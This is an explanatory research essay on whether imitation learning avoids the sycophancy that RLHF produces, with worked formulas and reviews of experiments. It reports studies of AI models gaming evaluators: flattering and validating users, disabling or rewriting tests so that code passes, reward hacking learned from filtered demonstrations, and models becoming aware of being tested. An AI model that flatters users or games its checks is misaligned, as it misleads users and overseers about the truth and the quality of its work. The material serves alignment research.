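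The low human figures for the other behaviours may be unreliable. *Social Sycophancy* cautions that the Reddit advice passes between strangers and may not represent advice between people who are close. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that part of the benchmark consists of cases that Reddit users had already judged against the poster. The human answers to those posts are top-voted comments, so they were almost bound to be critical. Votes are a form of approval, but they come from onlookers, who may enjoy a blunt reply that the poster would hate. A commenter can therefore be seeking approval and still score close to zero on validation.

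The figures for assistants may also exaggerate the problem. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth as sycophancy. Its researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna write replies to score as low as possible on all three behaviours. These replies passed both ELEPHANT and the rival test for sycophancy, but most failed a separate test of whether a reply gives the user as much validation as the situation warrants. A model trained on terse Reddit comments could fail the same way. Some of the 50-point gap in validation is probably kindness that a good adviser would also show.

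Even allowing generously for all this, copying ordinary human advice would probably make an assistant please its users less. An exact imitator of the people in the first set would validate 22% of askers instead of 72%, and hedge in 21% of answers instead of 84%.

Cheng and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although it used DPO rather than imitation. They built preference pairs from a model's own answers, preferring the validating answer when a person had validated the asker and the non-validating one when the person had not. Before this training, Llama-3-8B scored 59 points above people on validation for the advice requests. Afterwards, it scored 12 points below them on requests it had not seen. The same procedure failed for framing, which measures whether an answer accepts the asker's premise, and the model stayed about 30 points above people. Human behaviour can therefore serve as a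 target that reduces some kinds of pleasing, but accepting a premise is harder to train away than validating the asker.

Training on human verdicts alone worked less well. The 2025 version tested supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit judging task and several ways of prompting. None of these methods beat the best unmodified assistant on a measure that combines identifying posters who were at fault with not blaming those who weren't.

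### When the demonstrators are models

The 22% estimate assumes that people write the demonstrations, but Tülu 3's SFT data is mostly model-written, which is not unusual. Yang and colleagues studied Tülu 3 alongside OLMo 3 (also from the Allen Institute for AI) and Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3. They report that much of the SFT data in these recipes came from frontier models that had already been through preference training. By the end of SFT, all three models validated users far more often than people do, which is hard to explain if they were copying ordinary human advice.

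The running example shows how approval-seeking can pass from one model to another. Suppose a developer takes the model that agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and applies RLHF at pressure 5, so that it agrees 66% of the time. A second developer uses this model to write demonstrations and trains a student on them with SFT alone. No rater sees the student's answers, yet a student that copies its teacher exactly agrees 66% of the time. If people wrote half of the demonstrations and agreed 30% of the time, the student would agree 48% of the time.

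Suppose the second developer then applies RLHF as well, with raters who have the same preferences. The student starts from its teacher's distribution, so the two reweightings multiply. With π₀ for the original model, r for the reward, and k₁ and k₂ for the two pressures, the result is:

> π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( (k₁ + k₂) · r(x, y) )

Two rounds at pressure 5 have the same effect as one round at pressure 10, and the student ends up agreeing 90% of the time. Comparing the student before and after its own RLHF would show a rise of only 24 points, although approval produced the full rise of 60 points.

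Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this upstream influence, because the frontier models' training recipes are secret. As a preliminary check, they found a direction in each of the three models' internal activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't, and they scored training data by how far it pointed toward agreement. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of replies people wrote on Reddit, scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data in all three families, as one would expect if model-written demonstrations carried the extra agreeableness. But the measure may partly pick up tone, because the highest-scoring data also tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the lowest-scoring data was dry and factual.

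Even a developer who uses no model-written demonstrations can't entirely avoid chatbot output, because web text collected since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 includes a great deal of it. A base model trained on that text learns what assistants typically sound like. When it continues a conversation between a user and an AI, its most accurate prediction may be an assistant that tries to please the user.

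So removing raters from a model's own training doesn't remove their influence on it. A developer who wanted to remove that influence would need demonstrations and base text that predate chatbots, or a way to tell which demonstrations were shaped by approval.

### Whether demonstrations of gaming spread

The worry so far has been that a model copies a habit about as often as the demonstrations show it. It would be worse if a few demonstrations of pleasing or tricking an evaluator taught the model a broader tendency that appeared in tasks the demonstrations never covered.

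*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a paper on whether researchers can predict such effects from the training data, gives a simple example of gaming. A student tells a model that they will judge its suggestions by the number of relevant references, then asks how to improve a paper on climate change. A model that games this criterion suggests adding many references, whether or not they are relevant. From a few such examples, a model could learn to add references, or it could learn to find out how it will be judged and optimize for that.

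Demonstrations can be ambiguous in this way even when every one of them is correct. In one set-up in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), users propose a greatest common divisor for two numbers and ask the model to check it. The users in the training data are always right, and the model always confirms their answer. The model could learn from these examples to work out the answer and confirm the user's if it matches, or it could learn to confirm every time. Giving the model wrong answers shows whether it confirms those too. The ambiguity arises because the developer left out examples in which the user is wrong, not because the demonstrators sought anyone's approval.

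Some evidence suggests that training models on sycophantic demonstrations does little to make them misbehave in other ways. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen families on sycophantic answers about language research and politics, then tested them for falsehoods, deception and compliance with harmful requests. Measures of misbehaviour rose by less than 5 percentage points. However, three of the four models became significantly more likely to notice that they were being tested, which suggests that they had learned to pay attention to who was assessing them.

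*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how SFT on synthetic wrong advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, made GPT-4o misbehave broadly. Training on human-written data produced broad misbehaviour only if the resulting model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Copying human faults may therefore be safer than copying faults that a model was asked to produce. In one case, training on just 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code.

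*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about gaming copied from demonstrations. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test that checks it, and it can edit both. It can therefore solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that anything passes. Although the evaluator is a program rather than a person, rewriting the test is a clear case of evaluator-pleasing, and the researchers can count every instance exactly.

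The demonstrations were about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Fewer than 200 of them, about 1.2%, were cheats. After supervised fine-tuning on this data, the models cheated at a rate close to zero, which is roughly what proponents of imitation would expect. If the models had learned to cheat whenever they were stuck, they would have cheated more than o4-mini, because they are weaker and get stuck more often.

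The problem appeared during reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing the test. Only two of eight models had learned to cheat at this stage without the demonstrations. With them, some of the other six also learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. The demonstrations had given reinforcement learning a behavior to amplify, as in the earlier example of a trick that an imitator uses one time in a thousand. But Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

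The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the two models that stayed below 20% after seeing nearly 200 cheats among 15,600 examples. In a second experiment, it saw 100 cheats among 2,000 examples and reached about 80% after reinforcement learning.

The models also copied the demonstrated way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the demonstrations, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 85% of problems at temperature 1 and on 96% when it always took the most likely token, so the developer's choice of decoding made the copied habit more visible. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% either way, as would happen if it almost always cheated on some problems and almost never on others.

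After SFT alone, the model almost never cheated. A small flaw in the demonstrations became a general habit only when reinforcement learning rewarded it. The cheating then spread to ordinary programming problems, where a model can cheat by copying the expected outputs from the tests it is shown.

The cheats had entered the training data because Khalifa and colleagues followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, including those that passed by cheating.

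## The view that selecting demonstrations by rating restores the incentive

In that experiment, a program selected which demonstrations to keep. Often people select them instead, either directly or through a model of their judgements, so the selection depends on what people like. If raters discard the answers they dislike and the model learns to copy the rest, their preferences influence the training again, even though nobody scores what the trained model writes.

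### Where approval enters the data

Approval can shape the demonstrations before anyone writes one. Ouyang and colleagues describe the screening test OpenAI used to choose InstructGPT's contractors. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often the applicants' labels matched their own. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the labels and an average grade of 6 for the writing, though they didn't apply these cut-offs rigidly. Some screening is unavoidable, because careless contractors write bad demonstrations. But this kind of screening favours people who already share the developers' judgement, so the demonstrators are likely to share the developers' blind spots too.

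Reviewers can also reject a demonstration after someone has written it. If a company pays only for accepted work, the demonstrator has a reason to learn what reviewers accept. In the running example, raters approve 80% of answers that agree with the user's false belief and 50% of answers that correct it. An agreeing answer therefore earns 60% more on average, and a demonstrator who notices this will write more of them. Approval then shapes the demonstrator's answers roughly as reinforcement learning would shape a model's, since the person tries things and repeats whatever gets approved. SFT trains the model to copy the result.

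Developers can also use votes to select training data. For WebText, the training set of its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of net upvotes. LIMA, a 2023 Meta model, was trained with SFT on only 1,000 demonstrations, three-quarters of them from online communities, and without RLHF. From the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the LIMA team took the top answer to each chosen question if it scored at least 10. They trusted Reddit's votes less because witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes there than informative ones, so they picked by hand from the most upvoted posts.

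OpenAI used a more direct method, called FeedME, for several models that it offered in 2022, including text-davinci-002. Its documentation describes SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. This training used no reward model or reinforcement learning loop, though many people assumed that the models were produced by RLHF. The training still made the outputs that raters liked best more likely, so FeedME models are a natural place to look for sycophancy produced by filtered imitation.

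Users of image generators often do the selecting themselves. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt and the user picks a favourite to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from pictures that pleased the person who asked for them.

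Newer training recipes automate the selection of demonstrations. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes sampling typically 10 to 30 answers to a prompt from the latest model, using a reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuning on it, over six rounds of post-training. For agents that carry out research tasks, the survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes two ways to build data for supervised fine-tuning: collecting correct solutions from a stronger model, or repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output. A filter for correctness need not depend on anyone's approval, but it can still select the wrong examples. The filter that Khalifa and colleagues used discarded honest failures, so it could only raise the share of examples that cheated.

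### What one round of filtering does

Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the source of demonstrations, human or model, gives answer y to prompt x. Let a(x, y) be the chance that raters accept that answer, and let α be the acceptance rate, the average of a over everything submitted for the prompt. Then the accepted demonstrations follow this distribution:

> accepted(y | x) = μ(y | x) · a(x, y) / α

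A model that fits the selected demonstrations perfectly learns their distribution instead of μ. The covariance formula for RLHF still applies, with a in place of the exponential weight, so a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with acceptance.

In the example, demonstrators agree with the false belief 30% of the time. Out of 100 submissions, raters accept 24 of the 30 answers that agree with the belief and 35 of the 70 that correct it, so 24 of the 59 accepted answers, or 41%, agree. The SFT loss has no term for approval, but a model trained on the accepted answers ends up agreeing 11 percentage points more often than the people who wrote the demonstrations.

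Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, here 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the effect depends on that ratio and not on the gap between the rates. Strict standards can therefore distort the data more than lenient ones. Suppose raters keep only the answers they consider outstanding, which are 20% of agreeing answers and 5% of correcting ones. The gap halves to 15 points, but the ratio rises to 4, and one round takes agreement from 30% to 63%. A developer who raises the bar to improve the data may select more strongly for whatever raters like most.

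Filtering also changes which questions appear in the training set. If the developer pools submissions and keeps only the accepted ones, questions whose answers are often rejected contribute fewer demonstrations. Questions to which every honest answer is unwelcome may nearly disappear, leaving the model with few examples of how to handle them.

One round of filtering is the same as RLHF at pressure 1 with log a as the reward. On the earlier scale, where the reward was the chance of approval itself, it corresponds to a fairly light pressure of about 1.6 in this example.

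There is also a hard limit on what one round can do. No answer has more than a 100% chance of acceptance, so a(x, y) can't exceed 1, and therefore:

> accepted(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ 1 / α

At an acceptance rate of 59%, one round of selection can make a behaviour at most 1.7 times as common. The invented quotation from the earlier example goes from one in 1,000 answers to about one in 590. Even if raters accepted only a tenth of submissions, it could reach at most one in 100. In RLHF at pressure 30, by contrast, it appeared in more than half of all answers.

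The KL divergence of the accepted data from the submitted data also can't exceed log(1/α), which is 2.3 nats at an acceptance rate of 10%. Cohen and colleagues allowed their agent far more, 10 or 20 nats.

This is the best argument that filtered imitation remains safer than RLHF, but it only limits what filtering does to the submissions, not how contractors produce them. A contractor paid for acceptance can invent a new way of impressing reviewers and use it in every later answer, so that it is no longer rare by the time the answers are filtered. The limit also doesn't cover a model that fits the data badly or generalises from it in an unexpected way.

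### What repeated rounds do

Suppose the developer now lets the trained model write the next batch of candidates, and the same raters filter those. The model starts from 41% agreement, so the second round brings it to 52% and a third to 64%. The table gives the share of agreeing answers for different raters, assuming that each model fits its data exactly:

| Raters accept agreeing / correcting answers | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
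|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 50% | 30% | 41% | 52% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% / 5% | 30% | 63% | 87% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 65% / 65% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% / 80% | 30% | 21% | 14% | 9% | 0.4% |

Three rounds of selection with the original raters raise agreement nearly as much as RLHF at pressure 5, which raised it to 66%. Agreement passes 50% in the second round. An assistant that always gives the likelier of the two answers therefore corrects every user after the first round and none after the second.

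With the original raters, the invented quotation appears in 3% of answers after ten rounds, 22% after twenty and 73% after thirty. Sharper selection spreads it much faster. Ferbach and colleagues show that when a user picks one of K candidates, no candidate becomes more than K times as likely in one round, but these limits multiply across rounds. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, a trick that starts in one answer in a thousand and wins whenever it appears reaches 64% after five rounds. With ten candidates, the combined limit after six rounds is a factor of a million, which is too high to protect against such a trick.

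In their paper's model, the user's choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to K candidates, and the next model trains only on the chosen outputs. The paper shows that when K is very large, t rounds give the same distribution as RLHF with its penalty β set to 1/t. Retraining ten times on chosen outputs is therefore like running RLHF once with β set to 0.1, though the model never has access to the reward or to the rejected candidates. Each round is guaranteed to improve the average of e^r, where r is the reward, by an amount that grows with how much e^r varies between outputs. This improvement shrinks towards zero as the outputs become equally well liked, and by then only the highest-rated kinds are left.

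Users' tastes stay fixed in that analysis, but Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them drift towards whatever the model currently produces. When the model trains only on outputs that users chose, almost any kind of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' preferences. The result depends on the starting point rather than on any lasting judgement of quality. Raters could similarly get used to agreeable answers and come to regard a plain correction as rude. Wei and colleagues tested their theory on image generators and on GPT-2 writing news text, so they have no direct evidence about flattery.

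Including the original human demonstrations in each round limits this process. Suppose that half the training data in every round are those demonstrations, with 30% agreement, and half are filtered model outputs. Agreement then settles at 42% instead of climbing towards 100%. If only a tenth of the data are original, it settles at 82%. Wei and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a large enough share of reference data in each round leads the system to the same stable outcome wherever it started. Ferbach and colleagues add that, even with reference data mixed in, selection still raises the average reward above that of the reference data, just as 42% is above 30%.

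The effect appears in real image models too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) retrained a generator on chosen pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Aeroplanes were the most liked class, and the generator produced more and more of them. Adding real photographs brought the mix of classes closer to the real one, but a limited amount did not protect the model against people who chose pictures maliciously. Anyone who selects demonstrations by public vote faces the same risk.

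### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

The results so far concern the distribution a perfect learner would reach. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) instead compares the training objectives. It proves that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective, so improving the imitation raises a guaranteed minimum for the reward.

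The reward R is 1 if an answer passes the filter and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning would maximise J, the average reward of the model's own answers, which is simply the share of them that raters would accept. The developer has only answers from the source μ, so the proof begins by rewriting J as an average over those, giving more weight to answers that the model π produces more often than the source does:

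> J = average of R · π(y | x) / μ(y | x), over answers y from the source

Next comes a standard inequality, u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive number u and is an equality only at u = 1. Put π/μ in place of u. The term with log μ doesn't depend on the model, so it goes into a constant, and R removes every rejected answer from the average. What remains is:

> J ≥ α · (average of log π(y | x) over accepted demonstrations) + constant

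The average on the right is the SFT objective on the filtered data. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) give the same proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, with the acceptance rate α as an explicit factor. Qin and Springenberg note that researchers in robotics and control have long used the connection under the name reward-weighted regression, but that it had received little attention in work on large language models.

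A lower bound is informative only while it is close to the quantity it bounds. Here the two are equal when the model matches the source, and they separate as the model moves away from it. At the start of the running example, raters would accept 59% of the model's answers, and the bound is also 59%. After SFT on the accepted demonstrations, the bound rises to 60.5% and the true acceptance rate to 62.2%. A model that always agreed with the user would reach an acceptance rate of 80%, but SFT does not push the model toward this. Such a model would give zero probability to the 35 accepted answers that correct the user, and the logarithm of zero would send the bound to minus infinity. SFT penalizes a model for abandoning any kind of answer that raters accepted, even if they accepted another kind more often.

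Qin and Springenberg make the same point with a two-armed slot machine. The left arm pays half the time and the right arm always pays. Someone pulls both equally often, and the developer keeps only the pulls that paid. Two-thirds of those are on the right, so a model trained on them pulls right two-thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, though it could earn 1 by always pulling right. It can't learn from the left arm's failures, because the filter has removed them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which training without bad examples keeps the model close to the source of its data. This limits progress until the developer samples a new batch from the updated model.

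This inefficiency is a safeguard against evaluator-pleasing, but researchers want to remove it. Qin and Springenberg propose a version of SFT that gives more weight to accepted answers as the model comes to favour them, which tightens the bound. In the slot machine, their version learns to pull right every time. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition maths problems, it scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for the best comparable model they list from ordinary SFT on 1,000 examples. If raters prefer agreement, the same improvement would push the model past 41% agreement and towards agreeing every time.

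The proof also assumes that the model gives only answers the source could have given. It doesn't cover tricks that no demonstrator would ever use, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equally dangerous in the case that most worries critics of RLHF.

### What the equivalence implies about pleasing raters

Any pressure to please has to come from what the reward measures, so filtered SFT doesn't train models to please merely because it is reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) confirms that unfiltered SFT can be written as reinforcement learning too. If that form were enough to create the pressure, even copying a scrupulously honest person would create it.

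In the last row of the table above, where raters accept corrections more readily than agreement, the same filter cuts agreement from 30% to 9% in three rounds, whereas unfiltered imitation leaves it at 30%. Filtering can therefore be better than not filtering if the raters can tell a good answer from a pleasing one. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, selection by real reward models reduced agreement with users' errors on most prompts and increased it on the others.

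The choice of who selects the demonstrations affects which of these cases is more likely. Reviewers and forum voters mostly judge answers meant for someone else, so training on users' choices among answers to their own questions comes closest to rewarding sycophancy directly.

It also matters whose answers the raters score. If people write the demonstrations and raters filter them once, the raters can only choose among what people wrote, and the limit of 1/α holds. If the model writes the candidates, even the formal difference from reinforcement learning can disappear. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that an SFT step on a model's own accepted outputs goes in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. The steps differ only in size, by a factor equal to the share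 of outputs accepted. For outputs from another source, the directions match only if extra weights correct for the difference between that source and the model.

Selecting demonstrations by rating can resemble reinforcement learning to different degrees. A developer who takes one small training step on each new batch of accepted outputs is effectively doing reinforcement learning, whereas one who trains to convergence on a single batch and stops gets only the limited effect of one round of filtering. FeedME trained on human demonstrations and top-rated model outputs, so it falls between RLHF and plain imitation. How close it came to RLHF depends on how many rounds OpenAI ran and how often raters gave the top mark to answers that were more pleasing but no better.

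### When the filter makes no mistakes

Replacing biased raters with better ones may not solve the problem. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) removed every bad outcome from a model's demonstrations, but training on the remaining ones still made the model behave worse.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with some tests, one of which was wrong. An honest program would fail that test, so to pass them all the model had to cheat by writing special code for that one case. While collecting demonstrations, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It cheated in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and used a model as a judge to help remove any remaining cheats. They then checked the data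 by hand and caught two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 demonstrations, all with honest final code.

Before training, the researchers replaced the instruction to cheat with a neutral prompt. The fine-tuned model then cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as much as a model trained only on examples of cheating with the instruction left in. When they trained on honest answers and kept the instruction, cheating fell.

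The likely explanation is that the filter checked only the final code, while SFT also trained the model on the reasoning that came before it. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In some, the model considered a workaround but rejected it. The instruction in the original setting accounted for this reasoning. Training without the instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted, and on new problems it sometimes acted on that reasoning.

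This fits the filtering formula, in which selection reduces a trait only if the trait lowers the chance of acceptance. Among answers with honest code, thinking about how to game the tests did not lower that chance. The instruction had also made such thoughts much more common in the answers being filtered than in the model's ordinary answers.

One reader suggested that filtering might have favoured problems that are hard to cheat on, where a model can talk about cheating without doing it. Azarbal and colleagues replied that sampling ten answers often gave them an honest one even for problems that invited cheating. The model's outputs might also have carried hidden statistical traces of the instruction that only a copy of the same model could pick up, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already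 cheated a great deal before training. But every model cheated more than one trained with the instruction left in place, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation.

The experiment covers one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not train on the final code alone, which would show directly whether the reasoning is responsible. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The comparison with training on cheats is less striking than it sounds, because only the prompts used in that training kept the instruction to cheat. A model trained on them may simply have learned to follow instructions.

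Paid demonstrators may work under similar conditions. A contractor writes with the reviewers' guidelines and the risk of rejection in mind, and the training prompt usually contains neither. Even if reviewers reject every flattering answer, the accepted ones may still show signs that the writer was working out what the reviewer wanted, especially if they include the writer's reasoning. Nobody has tested this with human demonstrators. In follow-up work, Azarbal and others reversed the prompt change. They generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and train on them under a more tolerant one, so that the model learns to behave well without the warning.

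## The view that imitation is too weak to replace approval

The fourth view is that an assistant trained on everything a group of careful people write, with no filters, would not be good enough. A perfect copy performs each task only as well as its demonstrators, and a real copy often does worse. To do better, a developer has to reward good results. For a summary or a piece of advice, the only measure of a good result may be somebody's opinion of it, and rewarding that opinion brings back the incentive to please.

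That last step doesn't always follow, because a program can check some results without a human evaluator. So it matters on which tasks imitation falls short, as well as by how much.

### When the closest copy is the worst one

Christiano thinks imitation is safer than RLHF in one respect, but he has also argued against relying on it. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses the rest of the time. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it takes ten seconds. It can also make the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does.

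The developer wants the robot to stack slowly. But the person never does that, so no demonstration encourages it. Let f be the robot's chance of failing, and ε the tiny chance that it somehow manages a fast stack. The SFT objective is then:

> 0.95 · log ε + 0.05 · log f

The robot's hardware fixes ε, so training can only improve the second term, which is largest when the robot fails as often as possible. Failing as often as possible also brings the robot closest to the person by other measures. A robot that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. The KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's is log 20, about 3 nats, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly.

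A similar problem could arise with a language model. Suppose an expert looks up every reference before citing it. A model without access to a library can't copy that step, but it can still copy how a reference looks. The developer would rather the model admitted that it couldn't check, but the expert never had to make that admission.

Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will do only what its demonstrator would do, and that developers shouldn't want this guarantee. He thinks the sensible fallback is to maximise something, which could be the outcome itself, such as a standing pile of blocks, or a rater's score for how well a robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The rater's score is a form of approval.

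### Why judging can be easier to learn than doing

Even if a model could match its demonstrators, it might need fewer examples to learn to recognize a good answer than to learn to write one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this idea to explain a puzzle about offline and online learning from raters' choices. The offline method is ordinary DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. The online method, like RLHF, fits a reward model to the same pairs and uses it to score the assistant's new answers.

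In theory, training a reward model first shouldn't work better than training the assistant directly on the pairs. The reward model can't contain more information about the raters than the pairs do, and the assistant's new answers add no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same solution if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the assistant can represent the same set of reward functions.

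They also show that a model gains nothing merely by comparing its own answers with demonstrations. Suppose each training step raises the log-probability of a demonstration and lowers that of an answer the model has just written. The second part averages to zero because the probabilities of all the model's answers must add up to 1, so on average only the SFT step remains.

In practice, online training does better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same data, starting checkpoint and optimiser for both methods. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. The online models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they trained on all the preference data or a fraction of it. A round of online training even improved a model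 already trained with DPO, without any new human data.

Swamy and colleagues find weaknesses in five possible explanations:

- Feedback on the model's own answers may be more useful. But this feedback comes from a reward model fitted to the old pairs, so it contains nothing new about the raters.
- Online training may do more to keep the model close to its starting point. But the gap remained when both methods used the same penalty for moving away.
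- The extra examples may make the optimisation easier. But nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result.
- Reward models may be able to use more varied data. But the online round still helped when every answer in the data came from one SFT model.
- Reward models may cope better with unfamiliar answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, and this explanation doesn't account for that.

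They prefer a sixth explanation, which they call the generation–verification gap. For example, a judge of a maze solution only needs to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but someone walking the maze must know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. If the rule for judging is simple, the online method can learn it first and then search only for assistants that do well by that rule, whereas DPO has to search among all possible assistants.

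If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First they cut the summaries to two words, which made writing them about as simple as judging them, and the online round added only about 1 point to the win rate. Then they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's. Computing this score requires the reference, and anyone who has the reference can copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. With this judge, the online round brought no improvement.

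The experiments support the idea for summarisation, but both methods learned from preferences, not demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to demonstrations by analogy and by citing others' work. They also predict that the gap would vanish with unlimited data, so the advantage lies in needing less data. A simple rule also isn't always the right one. Agreement with the user is a very simple feature of an answer, so a reward model might learn to reward it from few examples too, though they didn't test this.

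### Whether people's preferences measure ability

The early evidence that RLHF beats imitation came from people's preferences. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation, people preferred the RLHF models' summaries to human-written reference summaries. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations.

These results show that RLHF produces answers people like, which is what it trains for. They can't show how much of the improvement comes from greater ability. In the running example, a model that always endorses the user's false belief is never right, but a preference test would rank it above one that copies the demonstrators.

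Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models provide less circular evidence. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Bercovich, Levy and colleagues describe two rounds of training a 49-billion-parameter model to score highly on a reward model. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark meant to reflect human preferences in conversation, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. The model also improved on all their other benchmarks except one for following instructions. These gains included maths and programming, which the reward model wasn't designed for, and the researchers speculate that RLHF helped the model use knowledge it already had. Training for approval can therefore improve more than approval ratings, although a developer who wanted better maths could reward correct answers directly.

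### Imitation and reinforcement learning on tasks with right answers

Tasks with right answers allow a fairer comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek made training on such tasks famous with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reasoning abilities can develop through pure reinforcement learning, without human-written examples of reasoning. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that the reward is 1 for a correct answer to a maths or programming problem and 0 otherwise.

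Nvidia and others then used R1 as a demonstrator for their own models. The largest Llama-Nemotron model, with 253 billion parameters, first learned by SFT on R1's reasoning. It scored 66.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, against R1's 71.5%. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers then raised its score to 76.0%. It also raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 60.4% to 72.5%, above R1's 70.0%. Bercovich and colleagues conclude that a student model can't surpass its teacher without reinforcement learning. This stage took about 140,000 hours of H100 chip time. The team used it only for the largest model, partly because early tests suggested that smaller models learn better from a teacher.

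Research on small models supports that exception. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on science and general reasoning problems. SFT on answers from another model of the same size beat reinforcement learning on the same problems. Using SFT for the easier problems and reinforcement learning for the hard ones worked best. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) found an even larger advantage for imitation. Their 3-billion-parameter model had to work out why a simulated AI training run had failed, and a program graded its diagnosis.

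| Average score (%) | Before | SFT only | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, four reasoning benchmarks | 27.9 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Sagtani and Garg, hard diagnosis tasks | 30.9 | 82.8 | 32.5 | 83.0 |

In Sagtani and Garg's experiment, nearly all the improvement came from 1,200 demonstrations. They argue that reinforcement learning added little because, after SFT, the model tended to make the same mistake every time. The algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it learns nothing from a group with identical scores. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model had not fully mastered, all three sampled answers received the same score. The experiment was small, with only 60 reinforcement learning steps, and the demonstrations were perfect because the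 program that generated the tasks also wrote the answers.

Other comparisons favour reinforcement learning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tested abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for a set of observations. It compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on synthetic chains of reasoning for the same training problems. Reinforcement learning did better on every new task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that SFT on a stronger model's outputs made a weaker model worse at maths, perhaps by overwriting its existing knowledge.

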